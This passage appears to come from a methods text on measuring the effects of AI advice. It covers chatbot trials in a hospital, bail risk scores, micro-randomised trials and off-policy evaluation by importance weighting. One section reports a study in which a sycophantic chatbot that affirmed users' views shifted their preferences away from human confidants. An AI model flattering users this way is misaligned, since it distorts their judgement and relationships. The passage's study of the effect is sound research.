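Asking people for a first answer before they get advice can reduce the number of participants needed. Maier and colleagues did this in the two groups that talked to an advisor, and their published statistics imply that the first answer accounted for about 69% of the variation in final donations. Comparing people who started from similar amounts removes that variation, so about a third as many participants would give the same precision. But someone who has already named an amount may be more reluctant to change it. The people who decided alone gave no first answer, so the researchers could adjust only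 the comparison between ChatGPT and human advisors.

### Who can use the assistant

Outside a laboratory, an experimenter can't make people read advice but can randomly choose who is offered it. The *offer effect* is the average effect of being offered advice, whether or not the person uses it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, measured this at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. For about two-thirds of the physicians in the experiment, adults who booked an appointment online in June 2025 had an even chance of receiving a link to a health chatbot they could use before the visit. The analysis covers 11,666 visits to these physicians. Patients had received the link in 5,828 of them, and used the chatbot before 998 of those 5,828 visits (17.1%).

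The offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87%. It raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from an average of 23%. Both changes match the chatbot's advice. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time. It usually added a warning when it mentioned medicines, including about 90% of the time for antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine.

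These figures compare everyone who received the link with everyone who did not. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because users were younger and more often male, employed and new to the hospital. Any of those differences could affect what a doctor prescribes.

A hospital deciding whether to send such links to all its patients needs the offer effect. Someone who wants to know how strongly the chatbot influences the people who use it needs the *complier effect*, the average effect of using the advice among those who use it because it was offered. If the offer changes nothing for people who ignore it, the two are related by

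offer effect = 0.171 × effect on users + 0.829 × 0

Dividing the fall of 4.6 points by 0.171 gives a fall of 27 points among users. The other outcomes work the same way.

| Outcome | Offer effect (points) | Complier effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return visit within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

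This division depends on several assumptions. The hospital must offer the chatbot at random, which its booking system ensured. There must be no patients who would use the chatbot only if the hospital didn't offer it. There were none here, because patients without a link had no access. Offering the chatbot to one patient must also not affect another patient's treatment.

The most doubtful assumption is that the offer affects only people who use the chatbot. The hospital also sent a separate message encouraging patients to try it, which could have prompted some of them to prepare for the visit in other ways or to ask a different AI. If this made prescriptions one point less common among non-users, they would account for 0.8 of the 4.6 points, and the effect on users would be 22 points, not 27. The conversations were very short, with 1,192 exchanges across 956 visits, so most users asked one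 question and read one reply. A fall of 27 points is large for so little contact, which is a reason to suspect that some of it had another cause.

Low take-up also means an experiment needs more visits. If every patient had used the chatbot and testing had risen by 16 points, from 22% to 38%, about 125 visits per group would have been enough to detect the change. With 17% take-up, the difference between the groups shrinks to 2.7 points, and detecting it takes about 3,900 visits per group. The hospital had more than 5,800 visits in each group.

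The experiment also allows a comparison between what patients said they would do and what they did. Among patients who answered a survey after their visit, 84.5% of those offered the chatbot said they intended to follow the doctor's recommendations fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Yet hospital records show no meaningful difference in whether patients bought prescribed medicines or completed the tests their doctors ordered. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so those who did may be unusual. But a researcher with only the survey might have reported a fall in compliance that the records don't confirm.

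The complier effect also leaves out the 83% of cases in which patients ignored the link. Those patients might respond quite differently if they did use the chatbot, but an experiment that leaves use voluntary can't show how. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied such people in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked participants whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a person, then assigned the partner at random, so many got the one they hadn't chosen. Among the 944 people in the main analysis, only those who had wanted the AI rated its support above a person's. These are ratings of a five-minute conversation, not decisions, but they show that generalising from volunteers to everyone else can mislead.

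### Testing for spillover

Physicians as well as patients could have learned from the chatbot. A doctor who hears from several patients in a week that antibiotics may be unnecessary might start prescribing fewer to everyone, including patients who never saw a link. This effect, called *spillover*, would distort the comparison between the two groups. If it reduced prescriptions by 2 points for all of a doctor's patients, the comparison would still show a fall of 4.6 points, but the true effect on patients with a link would be a fall of 6.6 points.

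To test for this, Chen and colleagues randomised physicians before they randomised patients. They assigned 117 physicians to an exposed group, in which half of the online appointments came with a link to the chatbot, and 62 to an unexposed group, in which none did. They could then compare patients without a link across the two groups. None of these patients could use the chatbot, so any difference beyond chance would have to come from their doctors' contact with patients who had used it.

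The researchers found no significant difference in prescriptions, tests or return visits. The exposed physicians also did not treat patients differently from the unexposed ones after the experiment ended.

However, the doctors had little exposure. The 998 visits averaged between eight and nine per exposed doctor over the month, or about one in twelve of the visits booked online. About a third of the hospital's outpatients walked in without booking online and took no part. Doctors might react differently if half their patients arrived with an AI's advice, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the rate of exposure in their experiment.

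The test was also weaker than the number of visits suggests. Patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment, so 100 visits to one doctor carry less information than one visit to each of 100 doctors. The usual correction divides the number of visits by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of visits per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between doctors. The unexposed physicians had 6,010 visits, or about 97 each. If ρ were 0.05, these would carry as much information as about 1,040 independent visits, and a simple comparison could easily miss a spillover of one or two points.

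Patients without a link may have had AI advice from elsewhere. After the experiment, the unexposed physicians guessed on average that 16% of their patients had used AI before the visit, while the exposed physicians guessed 25%. These are only impressions, and the 25% is well above the recorded use of the hospital's chatbot. But if even some of that 16% had used AI, advice from other AIs may have made the measured effect smaller.

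### When to send a message

Some assistants send unprompted advice, such as a suggestion to take a walk, and an experimenter can randomise each of these messages separately. In a *micro-randomised trial*, the software randomly sends or withholds a message at every moment when it could send one. Each person goes through hundreds of these moments, getting a message at some and not at others.

The best-known example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, in which 37 adults used the app for 42 days. Each participant chose five times of day, about two and a half hours apart, when the app could send a suggestion. This gave 210 possible suggestion times per person and up to 7,770 in all. A wearable tracker counted the person's steps in the 30 minutes after each of these times.

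The design identifies the average effect of a suggestion over the next half hour, for people who already have the app and receive such suggestions regularly. This average can hide changes during the trial. If a suggestion added 100 steps on the first day and the effect then declined steadily to zero by the last, the average would be 50 steps, which would be wrong for most days. The design can also show how the effect varies with the time of day, the weather or the number of weeks in the trial. Klasnja, whose paper introduced the design, recommends it for learning when and for whom a message works.

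When the sensors indicated that someone was already walking, the app did not randomise and sent nothing. An analyst who counted those moments as ordinary cases of "no suggestion" would find many steps without a message and underestimate the effect of sending one. The analysis has to leave those moments out, so the result applies only to moments when the person was available.

With so many observations per person, researchers can learn a good deal from a few dozen people. But each moment is still a separate case, as with the man and his aspirin. Someone who has had three suggestions today may also ignore the fourth.

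Randomising moments can't show what the app does for people overall, because everyone in the trial has it. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a successor, HeartSteps II, that runs for a year and randomises motivational messages each morning as well as the walking suggestions. HeartSteps II also has no group without the app. Participants wear a tracker for a week before they get the app, but comparing later weeks with that one would mix the app's effect with changes in the weather, their health and their enthusiasm for a new device.

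The design suits small decisions that come up often and have quick results. It wouldn't help much with the woman who has stomach pain, because she decides once whether to see a doctor.

### Effects that build up

Advice can also change how people respond to later advice, which a single conversation can't reveal. Several recent trials have followed people over days or weeks.

The longest part of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) was a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that affirmed their views (the sycophantic version), a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. Most people still preferred to take such problems to friends and family rather than to the AI, but this preference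 was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with the neutral one.

That difference appeared early and then persisted. But participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. A one-day trial could have detected the first effect but would have underestimated the second.

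Longer trials also lose more people. In the chatbot groups, 15.7% of participants did not complete all 12 sessions. The group without a chatbot had only two surveys to complete, and 10% did not complete both. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, those who remained would seem more receptive than the original group. Ibrahim and colleagues based their main conclusions on comparisons between chatbots, where everyone had the same amount to do and dropout didn't differ significantly.

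*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind that tested whether personalised advice becomes more influential over time. The 992 participants discussed their relationships each day with one of three chatbots. One remembered earlier conversations, one had the participant's answers to a long survey, and one had no personal information. Self-reported uptake of advice rose from day to day with all three.

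All 992 people had five sessions, so the trial had no group with fewer sessions to compare them with and can't show whether using a chatbot more makes people rely on it more. Uptake could have risen because trust grew, because the topic changed each day or because participants got used to the questions. The analysis also includes only people who completed all five days, out of 1,107 who started.

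On the first day, participants reported less uptake with either personalised chatbot than with the ordinary one. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to remember yet, so its memory can't have caused the difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cause was the instructions, which told both personalised models how to tailor their replies. An experiment on one feature can easily change another along with it, and running a test before the feature can have any effect is a good way to detect this.

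Exposure may also change whom people ask for advice. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, a five-minute conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. They also analysed a 28-day study in which 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

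*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) appears to report on the same 28-day study. The heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence, but the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, and people who are lonely or already dependent may use it more. Voice conversations were associated with better well-being than text once the analysis adjusted for how long people talked. This comparison is less reliable than a randomised one because the version of the chatbot may have affected how long people talked. Adjusting for an effect of the treatment can create differences between groups that were alike at the start.

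To find out whether repeated advice makes people more compliant, an experimenter would have to randomise how much advice they get. Over the same three weeks, one group could have four conversations and another twelve. Everyone would then face the same new decision with the same advice, and the experimenter would record what they did.

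## Measuring decision quality when outcomes are seen only for some cases

The experiments described so far mostly measured whether advice changed people's decisions. An overseer may also want to know whether it improved them. Random assignment alone isn't enough to determine this because of the selective labels problem, in which a decision can determine whether anyone sees the outcome needed to judge it.

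The standard example is bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge typically either releases the person on a promise to return to court or sets bail, a cash deposit required before release. If the judge releases someone, later records show whether that person was arrested for a new offence. If the judge sets bail, no record can show what the person would have done on release. The missing "label" is the outcome that would mark the decision as right or wrong.

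An analyst could try to estimate the missing outcomes from people with similar files whom the judge released. But the judge may have set bail because of something that wasn't in the file, such as a remark by a lawyer at the hearing. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, warn that ignoring such private information makes evaluations misleading.

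### The difference between two unknown error rates

Suppose a court calculates a risk score for everyone arrested and shows it to the judge in a random half of cases. The judge can make two kinds of error. A *mistaken release* frees someone who then offends, and a *needless bail* demands money from someone who would not have offended if released. ("Offend" here means getting arrested for a new offence, since undetected crimes leave no record.)

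| Per 100 cases | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not offend | 60 | 62 |
| Released, offended (mistaken release) | 15 | 12 |
| Bail | 25 | 26 |
| Of these, would not have offended (needless bail) | unknown | unknown |

The trial shows the mistaken releases in each arm but not the needless bails. The judge alone made 15 errors if all the bail decisions were right and 40 if they were all needless. With the score, the judge made between 12 and 38. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the trial seems unable to show whether the score helped.

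Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, proved that it can. Because the court chose the cases at random, both arms contain the same share of people who would not offend if released, apart from chance differences. Some of these people are among the released and the rest are among the needless bails. If x is the number of needless bails without the score and y the number with it, then

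60 + x = 62 + y, so y = x − 2.

The score therefore prevented two needless bails per 100 cases, although nobody can tell how many remain or which defendants were affected. It also prevented three mistaken releases, so total errors fell by five, whether from 17 to 12 or from 40 to 35.

The calculation compares two averages. Each case counts as +1 if the judge released someone who offended, −1 if the judge released someone who did not, and 0 if the judge set bail. The average is −0.45 without the score and −0.50 with it, and the difference of −0.05 is the change in the error rate. Comparing only the number of new offences would be much less informative, because a score that led the judge to jail everyone might also reduce offences.

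Adding up the errors treats them as equally bad. Someone who thinks a needless bail is half as bad as a mistaken release can count it as half an error, so the total falls by four instead of five. The weight matters more when one kind of error rises and the other falls.

### Two trials of the same risk score

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Wisconsin trial that Raji and Liu's simulations were based on. In that trial, a single judge in Dane County saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation for release or cash bail.

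The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the score's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the score did influence the judge. But the judge set bail about equally often in both arms (25.2% and 25.6% of cases), and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate.

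The trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the counts for new crimes from a slightly earlier version of the same data.

| | Without score (943 cases) | With score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not offend | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released, offended | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
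| Bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

In a simple comparison of these counts, the error rate is 1.7 points lower with the score, with a standard error of about 3.7 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nine points fewer errors to more than five points more. If the score had prevented five errors per 100 cases, as in the invented example, a comparison like this would have detected it only about a quarter of the time. The published analysis also adjusts for facts about each case, which may narrow the range somewhat.

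These were interim data, from about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. The score again shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For instance, among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people committed a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

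A second trial of the same assessment, in four Utah counties, gave more favourable results. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from the trial. The judges' decisions were much harsher than the score's recommendations. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the score, judges set bail although it would have recommended release. This happened in 46.1% of all cases decided with the score.

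The published rates imply that, per 100 cases in Utah, the score prevented about 4.5 needless bails and caused about 0.8 more mistaken releases. If both errors count equally, that is 3.6 fewer errors per 100 cases (95% interval roughly 2 to 5). Judges with the score therefore did better unless a mistaken release is more than about five times as bad as a needless bail.

In Dane County, the score's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, so there was less needless bail for the score to prevent. That may explain why it helped in Utah but had no detectable benefit in Wisconsin, though the two court systems differ in many other ways. One judge's response to a score is also weak evidence about how other judges would respond.

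### Judging an algorithm that never decided

No algorithm decided cases alone in Dane County, but the researchers knew what the score recommended in every case, including those where the judge didn't see it. This is enough to bound how well the score would have performed if it had decided alone.

When the algorithm and the judge agree, they are right or wrong together, so only disagreements affect the comparison. In about 21 of every 100 cases without the score, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, and the records show what these people did. In about nine of every 100, the judge set bail where the algorithm recommended release, and nobody knows what these people would have done if released.

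Suppose 6 of the 21 offended, close to the rate among everyone the judge released. The algorithm would have avoided 6 mistaken releases and added 15 needless bails by setting bail for all 21. The result for the other nine depends on how many would have offended, so the analyst calculates it for both extremes.

| Algorithm's errors compared with the judge's, per 100 cases | If none of the nine would offend | If all nine would offend |
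|---|---|---|
| Needless bails | 6 more | 15 more |
| Mistaken releases | 6 fewer | 3 more |
| All errors | no difference | 18 more |

The algorithm would certainly set needless bail more often, but it could make either more or fewer mistaken releases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tighten such bounds by using both arms of the trial. Because the arms contain the same mix of people, outcomes seen in one arm limit the possible values of the unseen outcomes in the other.

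Their results follow the same pattern. The score alone would have produced substantially more needless bail than the judge, with no clear difference in mistaken releases. The abstract reports that replacing the judge with the score "yields worse classification performance", but for new crimes this depends on how one weighs the two errors. The data clearly favour the judge only if a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. With equal weights, the overall comparison is inconclusive, though the score's error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white arrestees. For new violent crimes, which are much rarer, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of the paper that the judge did better even if a needless bail was only 0.35 times as bad. The data did not favour the score at any weight they tried.

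The same method works for any algorithm whose decisions researchers can compute afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to act as a Dane County judge and choose between release and bail for each person. It also set substantially more needless bail than the real judge. Llama 3 is now an old model, and the researchers used a single prompt. The model was given only the inputs to the score, while the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and whatever the lawyers said at the hearing. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do with the full file. Researchers could test a current model on the same cases without letting it decide anything about a real person.

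In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Greiner, who helped to run the trial, said the score seemed "to be too harsh". He and Imai argued that recalibrating it could fix this. But the trial's records would be less informative about a more lenient version, because the unknown cases are those in which the algorithm would release someone for whom the judge set bail. An algorithm that set bail for everyone would leave no cases unknown, while one that released everyone would leave unknown the 25 cases per 100 in which the judge set bail. It could make anywhere from 25 fewer errors than the judge to 25 more. It is therefore much easier to show that a harsh algorithm is worse than the judge than that a lenient one is better.

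### What the method assumes

The derivation requires that the score affect offending only through the choice between release and bail. Dane County judges can also attach conditions to a release, such as monitoring or drug tests. Suppose the score's only effect is that the judge monitors some of the people released, which stops three of the 15 from offending. The table would then show 63 people released without an offence and 12 with one. The method would count three fewer mistaken releases and three fewer needless bails, six fewer errors in total, even though the judge had released the same people.

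The score could also affect arrestees through the lawyers on both sides. Griffin and colleagues report that prosecutors and defence attorneys saw it whenever the judge did. This is less of a concern in Utah, where judges decided from written files without a hearing.

The assumption is harder to defend when an AI advises the person whose outcome is being measured. A company that makes a health assistant could give advice to a random half of its users and count how many visits in each half turned out to be necessary. But in the hospital trial in Sichuan, the chatbot seems to have changed what doctors prescribed. If the company counted a visit as necessary whenever it ended in a prescription, the advice could change whether a visit was counted as necessary, as well as whether the user went.

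The method also assumes no spillover between cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only each person's first arrest, so that an earlier case could not influence a later one about the same person. But the judge could still learn from the score to give more weight to factors such as missed court dates, even in cases where the score isn't shown. The trial would then understate the score's effect.

### Whether a correct decision does any good

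So far, a bail decision has counted as correct if the person would have offended on release, even if bail did not prevent an offence. Many people pay the deposit and go free, so they can still offend. In the Dane County data, 53 of the 238 people given bail without the score had a new offence on record.

Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of Dane County arrestees would offend if released but not if bail were set, though they stress that the estimate is uncertain. If it is right, most of the bail decisions that count as correct prevented no offense, and even a judge who could perfectly predict who would offend on release could do little to reduce crime by choosing whom to set bail for.

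The alternative is to classify people by what they would do under both decisions. Imai, Shin and colleagues use four groups.

| Group | If released | If given bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not offend | Does not offend |
| Preventable | Offends | Does not offend |
| Hopeless | Offends | Offends |
| Backlash | Does not offend | Offends |

Someone might belong to the last group if raising bail money strained their finances so much that they turned to crime. A helpful score would lead judges to set bail more often for preventable people and less often for safe ones.

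No record shows both outcomes for the same person, so this approach needs stronger assumptions. In their analysis of Dane County, Imai, Jiang and colleagues assumed that bail never causes an offence, which removes the backlash group. With this assumption and random assignment, researchers can infer the direction of some effects. For example, if offences rise when the judge sees the score, the judge must be releasing more people in the preventable group.

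To estimate the size of these effects, the researchers also assumed no unmeasured confounding between the judge's decision and how people then behaved. The method for comparing error rates doesn't need this assumption. The assumption is doubtful in Dane County, where lawyers could tell the judge about an arrestee's job or family, so the researchers checked how their results would change if it were false. They found that the score had little overall effect, with suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

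The assumption is more plausible in Utah, because the researchers obtained the same materials the judges used, including the police accounts. But even with complete files, researchers can apply only some standards of decision quality. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, proved that, under this assumption, data can identify the average loss from a set of decisions only if the loss is *additive*. An additive loss is a sum of separate terms, each depending on what the person would do under one of the possible decisions, with no extra penalty for particular combinations of those responses.

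For example, suppose that 30% of people would offend if released and 25% if given bail. Perhaps 5% are preventable, 25% are hopeless and nobody is in the backlash group. But the same rates would result if 30% were preventable, 25% were in the backlash group and nobody was hopeless. Giving everyone bail reduces offences by five per 100 people in both cases, so an evaluator who cares only about the total can ignore the difference. But suppose an evaluator thinks that causing an offence is twice as bad as failing to prevent one. Bail for everyone then has a net benefit of five prevented offences in the first case. In the second, it prevents 30 offences but causes 25, which count as 50, so it does net harm equivalent to failing to prevent 20.

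## Estimating a new advising rule from logged advice

A company that compares ten versions of its health assistant by experiment has to try all ten on real users, including the bad ones. If the assistant already chooses its advice partly at random, the company can instead use its existing records to estimate what users would have done under an advising rule that nobody has tried. Computer scientists call this *off-policy evaluation*.

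### Weighting the records

The *importance weight* of a record is the probability that the target rule would give the logged advice in that context, divided by the probability with which the logging rule gave it (the propensity). The estimated booking rate under the target rule is the average of outcome times weight:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w × Y, with w = target rule's probability ÷ propensity

Suppose the target rule always writes "see a doctor". Users who heard "wait" get a weight of 0, because the target rule would never produce their records. Mild users had a 0.2 chance of hearing "see a doctor", so each one who heard it gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and stands in for five mild users. Each severe user who heard it gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. Of these users, 60 mild and 288 severe ones booked, so the estimate is

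(60/0.2 + 288/0.8) ÷ 1,000 = (300 + 360) ÷ 1,000 = 66%

For "always say wait", the estimate is (96/0.8 + 48/0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 36%. The difference between the two estimates is 30 points, which matches the true effect. The raw comparison on the same log gave 53 points.

To see why this works, take a mild user who would book if she heard "see a doctor". With probability 0.2 she hears it and adds 5 to the total, and with probability 0.8 she hears "wait" and adds nothing. On average she adds 1, which is what she would add if the target rule were running. A user who wouldn't book adds 0 either way. In general, for any context x, the propensity p cancels:

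Σ p(a|x) × [π(a|x) ÷ p(a|x)] × E[Y(a)|x] = Σ π(a|x) × E[Y(a)|x]

The sums run over the possible pieces of advice a, and π is the target rule. The left side is the average weighted outcome in the log, and the right side is the average outcome under the target rule. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many logs, though chance can make it wrong in any one. The cancellation requires both overlap, because dividing by a propensity of zero is impossible, and the absence of unmeasured confounding.

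The target rule can also be random. The newer model from the earlier example sends 10% of mild users and 90% of severe users to a doctor. The weights are 0.5 for advice it gives less often than the old model and 1.125 for advice it gives more often. The weighted total is 60 × 0.5 + 96 × 1.125 + 288 × 1.125 + 48 × 0.5 = 486 bookings, the same as before.

The idea comes from survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952. A pollster who reaches one in five young people and four in five retired people can count each young respondent five times and each retired one 1.25 times. Both the survey and the advice log are missing answers for a known reason.

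### What to record

For each case, the method needs the context, the advice, the outcome and the propensity. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe the mistakes that led them to build a Microsoft system that collects all four. They recommend saving the context, advice and propensity at the moment of the decision. If the log stores only a link to the user's profile, another program may update the profile before the analysis, and the analyst will then see a different context from the one the assistant was given.

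A later step can also change the decision. On Microsoft's MSN news site, editors sometimes overrode the algorithm by locking a story in place. A typical system would then log the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's choice.

The same thing could easily happen with a health assistant. Suppose a safety filter changes a quarter of the "wait" messages to mild users into "see a doctor". Then 240 mild users hear "see a doctor" instead of 120, so the true propensity is 0.4. If the log still records the propensity as 0.2, the 120 mild users who book count as 600, and the estimate for "always say see a doctor" comes to 96%.

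Checking the average weight would catch this error. Correct weights average 1 for any target rule, apart from chance, but here they sum to 1,600 over 1,000 records, an average of 1.6. Repeating the check for each kind of user can reveal errors in opposite directions that cancel out in the overall average. Passing the check doesn't rule out unmeasured confounding.

Outcomes need a fixed deadline. People who hear "see a doctor" may book the next morning, while those who hear "wait" may book a week later if the pain persists. An analyst who counts bookings after two days would then overstate the effect of the advice. Agarwal and colleagues' system waits the same amount of time for every outcome and records a default, such as "no click", if none arrives.

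### A test against live results

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes an early test of whether such estimates match reality. The test used about 40 million events from Yahoo! visitors whose front-page story the site had picked at random from about 20 candidates. To evaluate a new rule, the researchers kept only the events in which the rule would have picked the same story. Because the propensities were equal, each of these events has the same weight, so the estimate is just their click rate.

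They evaluated the rule that was choosing stories for other visitors on the same days, so they could compare their estimates with its actual click rates. The two were very close on each of the ten days, although the site broke some of the method's assumptions. For instance, people who see the same story repeatedly may stop clicking on it, so the researchers counted consecutive views of a story as one.

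This is good evidence for the method, but few advisors could meet the same conditions. Keeping only matching events discards 95% of the data when there are 20 options. Picking news stories at random also does little harm, whereas a health assistant can't choose at random whether to tell people with chest pain to wait.

### When a few records decide the result

An assistant that rarely gives some advice produces records with very large weights. The *effective sample size* measures the damage. It is the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information:

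effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

Under "always say see a doctor", 120 of the 1,000 records have a weight of 5 and 320 have a weight of 1.25. The sum of the weights is 1,000 and the sum of their squares is 3,500, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 ÷ 3,500, or about 286.

If the assistant had told only 1% of mild users to see a doctor, the log of 1,000 users would contain six such records, each with a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be about 17. The estimate would then depend largely on those six users. It would be 56% if two of them booked, 66% if three did, and 76% if four did.

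The effective sample size depends on the target rule as well as the log. For the newer model, which mostly agrees with the old one, the original log has an effective sample size of about 941 records. Logs are therefore much better for evaluating small changes to an advisor than for evaluating a very different one.

In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) ran a test in which 10,000 records had an effective sample size of 655. They considered this a moderate mismatch that should still allow a reasonable estimate.

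### Capping and rescaling the weights

One remedy is *clipping*, which caps the weights. In the 1% example, a cap of 10 cuts the weight of each of the six mild records from 100 to 10. Each booking among them then moves the estimate by one point instead of ten. But the estimate falls to (3 × 10 + 360) ÷ 1,000 = 39%, 27 points too low. With a cap of 50, it is 51%. Clipping makes the estimate more stable by giving less weight to the users the log has the least data on, but it biases the estimate downwards when outcomes can't be negative.

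Bottou and colleagues showed how to put bounds on this bias. With the cap of 10, the weights sum to 460 instead of 1,000, so the estimate leaves out 54% of what the target rule would do. The booking rate in that part must be between 0% and 100%, so the true figure is between 39% and 93%, before allowing for chance. If most of the uncertainty comes from this missing part, more data of the same kind won't help much, and the assistant would have to give the rare advice more often.

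Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives the *self-normalised* estimate. Suppose that, by luck, eight mild users rather than six hear "see a doctor", and four of them book. The ordinary estimate is (400 + 360) ÷ 1,000 = 76%. The weights sum to 1,200, so the self-normalised estimate is 760 ÷ 1,200 = 63%, much closer to the true 66%. The self-normalised estimate also can't exceed 100%, whereas the ordinary estimate would have been 116% if all eight had booked.

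Self-normalising introduces its own bias. With a single record, for example, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the estimate for the target rule is just the outcome observed under the logging rule. This bias shrinks as the log grows and is often worth accepting.

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the ordinary average with one that shrinks the influence of very large values. As an illustration, they estimated the mean of a quantity that is occasionally enormous and has a true mean of 1. With 1,000 draws, the mean squared error was 1.02 for the ordinary average and 0.06 for theirs. But their estimate was off by about 0.16 on average, and with the setting they used, this bias was no smaller at 10,000 draws.

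*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that its estimator beats self-normalised weighting, particularly when the analyst has the wrong model of the logging rule. The main complaint about weighting is still its large variance, which *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) gives as the reason to consider other methods when the old and new rules differ substantially.

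### Adding a model of the response

An analyst can avoid weights by predicting how each user would respond to the target rule's advice and averaging the predictions. This is the *outcome-model* estimate, or direct method. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of mild users and 80% of severe users book when told "see a doctor", but the true rates are 50% and 90%. The model's estimate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% = 56%, which is ten points too low. Adding more users to the calculation would not correct this error.

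The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model and uses the log to correct it:

estimate = average prediction under the target rule + (1/n) × Σ w × (outcome − prediction)

Among the 120 mild users who heard "see a doctor", the model predicts 48 bookings, but there were 60. Each of the 12 extra bookings has a weight of 5, so they add 60. Among the 320 severe users who heard it, the model predicts 256 bookings, but there were 288. Each of these 32 extra bookings has a weight of 1.25, so they add 40. Dividing the total of 100 by the 1,000 users gives a correction of 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 66%.

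If the model is right, the outcomes differ from the predictions only by chance. The correction then averages zero whatever the weights are, so wrong propensities don't bias the estimate. The table shows what happens when the log gives the wrong propensity for "see a doctor" among mild users, when the model is wrong, and when both are wrong. The true answer is 66% in every case.

| Recorded propensity (true: 0.2) | Model's predictions (true: 50%, 90%) | Model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
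|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40%, 80% | 56% | 66% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 50%, 90% | 66% | 51% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 40%, 80% | 56% | 51% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 40%, 80% | 56% | 156% | 84% |

In the last two rows both inputs are wrong, and so is the doubly robust estimate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) proves that the estimate's bias is the average of the model's error times the relative error in the propensity, defined as 1 − true ÷ recorded. In the third row, the bias is 0.6 × (−10 points) × 0.5 = −3 points, because the propensity is wrong only for the 60% of users who are mild. Multiplying two small errors gives a much smaller one. But recording 0.05 instead of 0.2 makes the relative error −3, which turns a ten-point error in the model into an 18-point error in the estimate.

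A doubly robust estimator therefore works if either the propensities or the model is right. It also requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding. If a confounder is missing from the log, neither the propensities nor the model is likely to be right. Dudík and colleagues' proof also assumes that the analyst fits the model on separate data.

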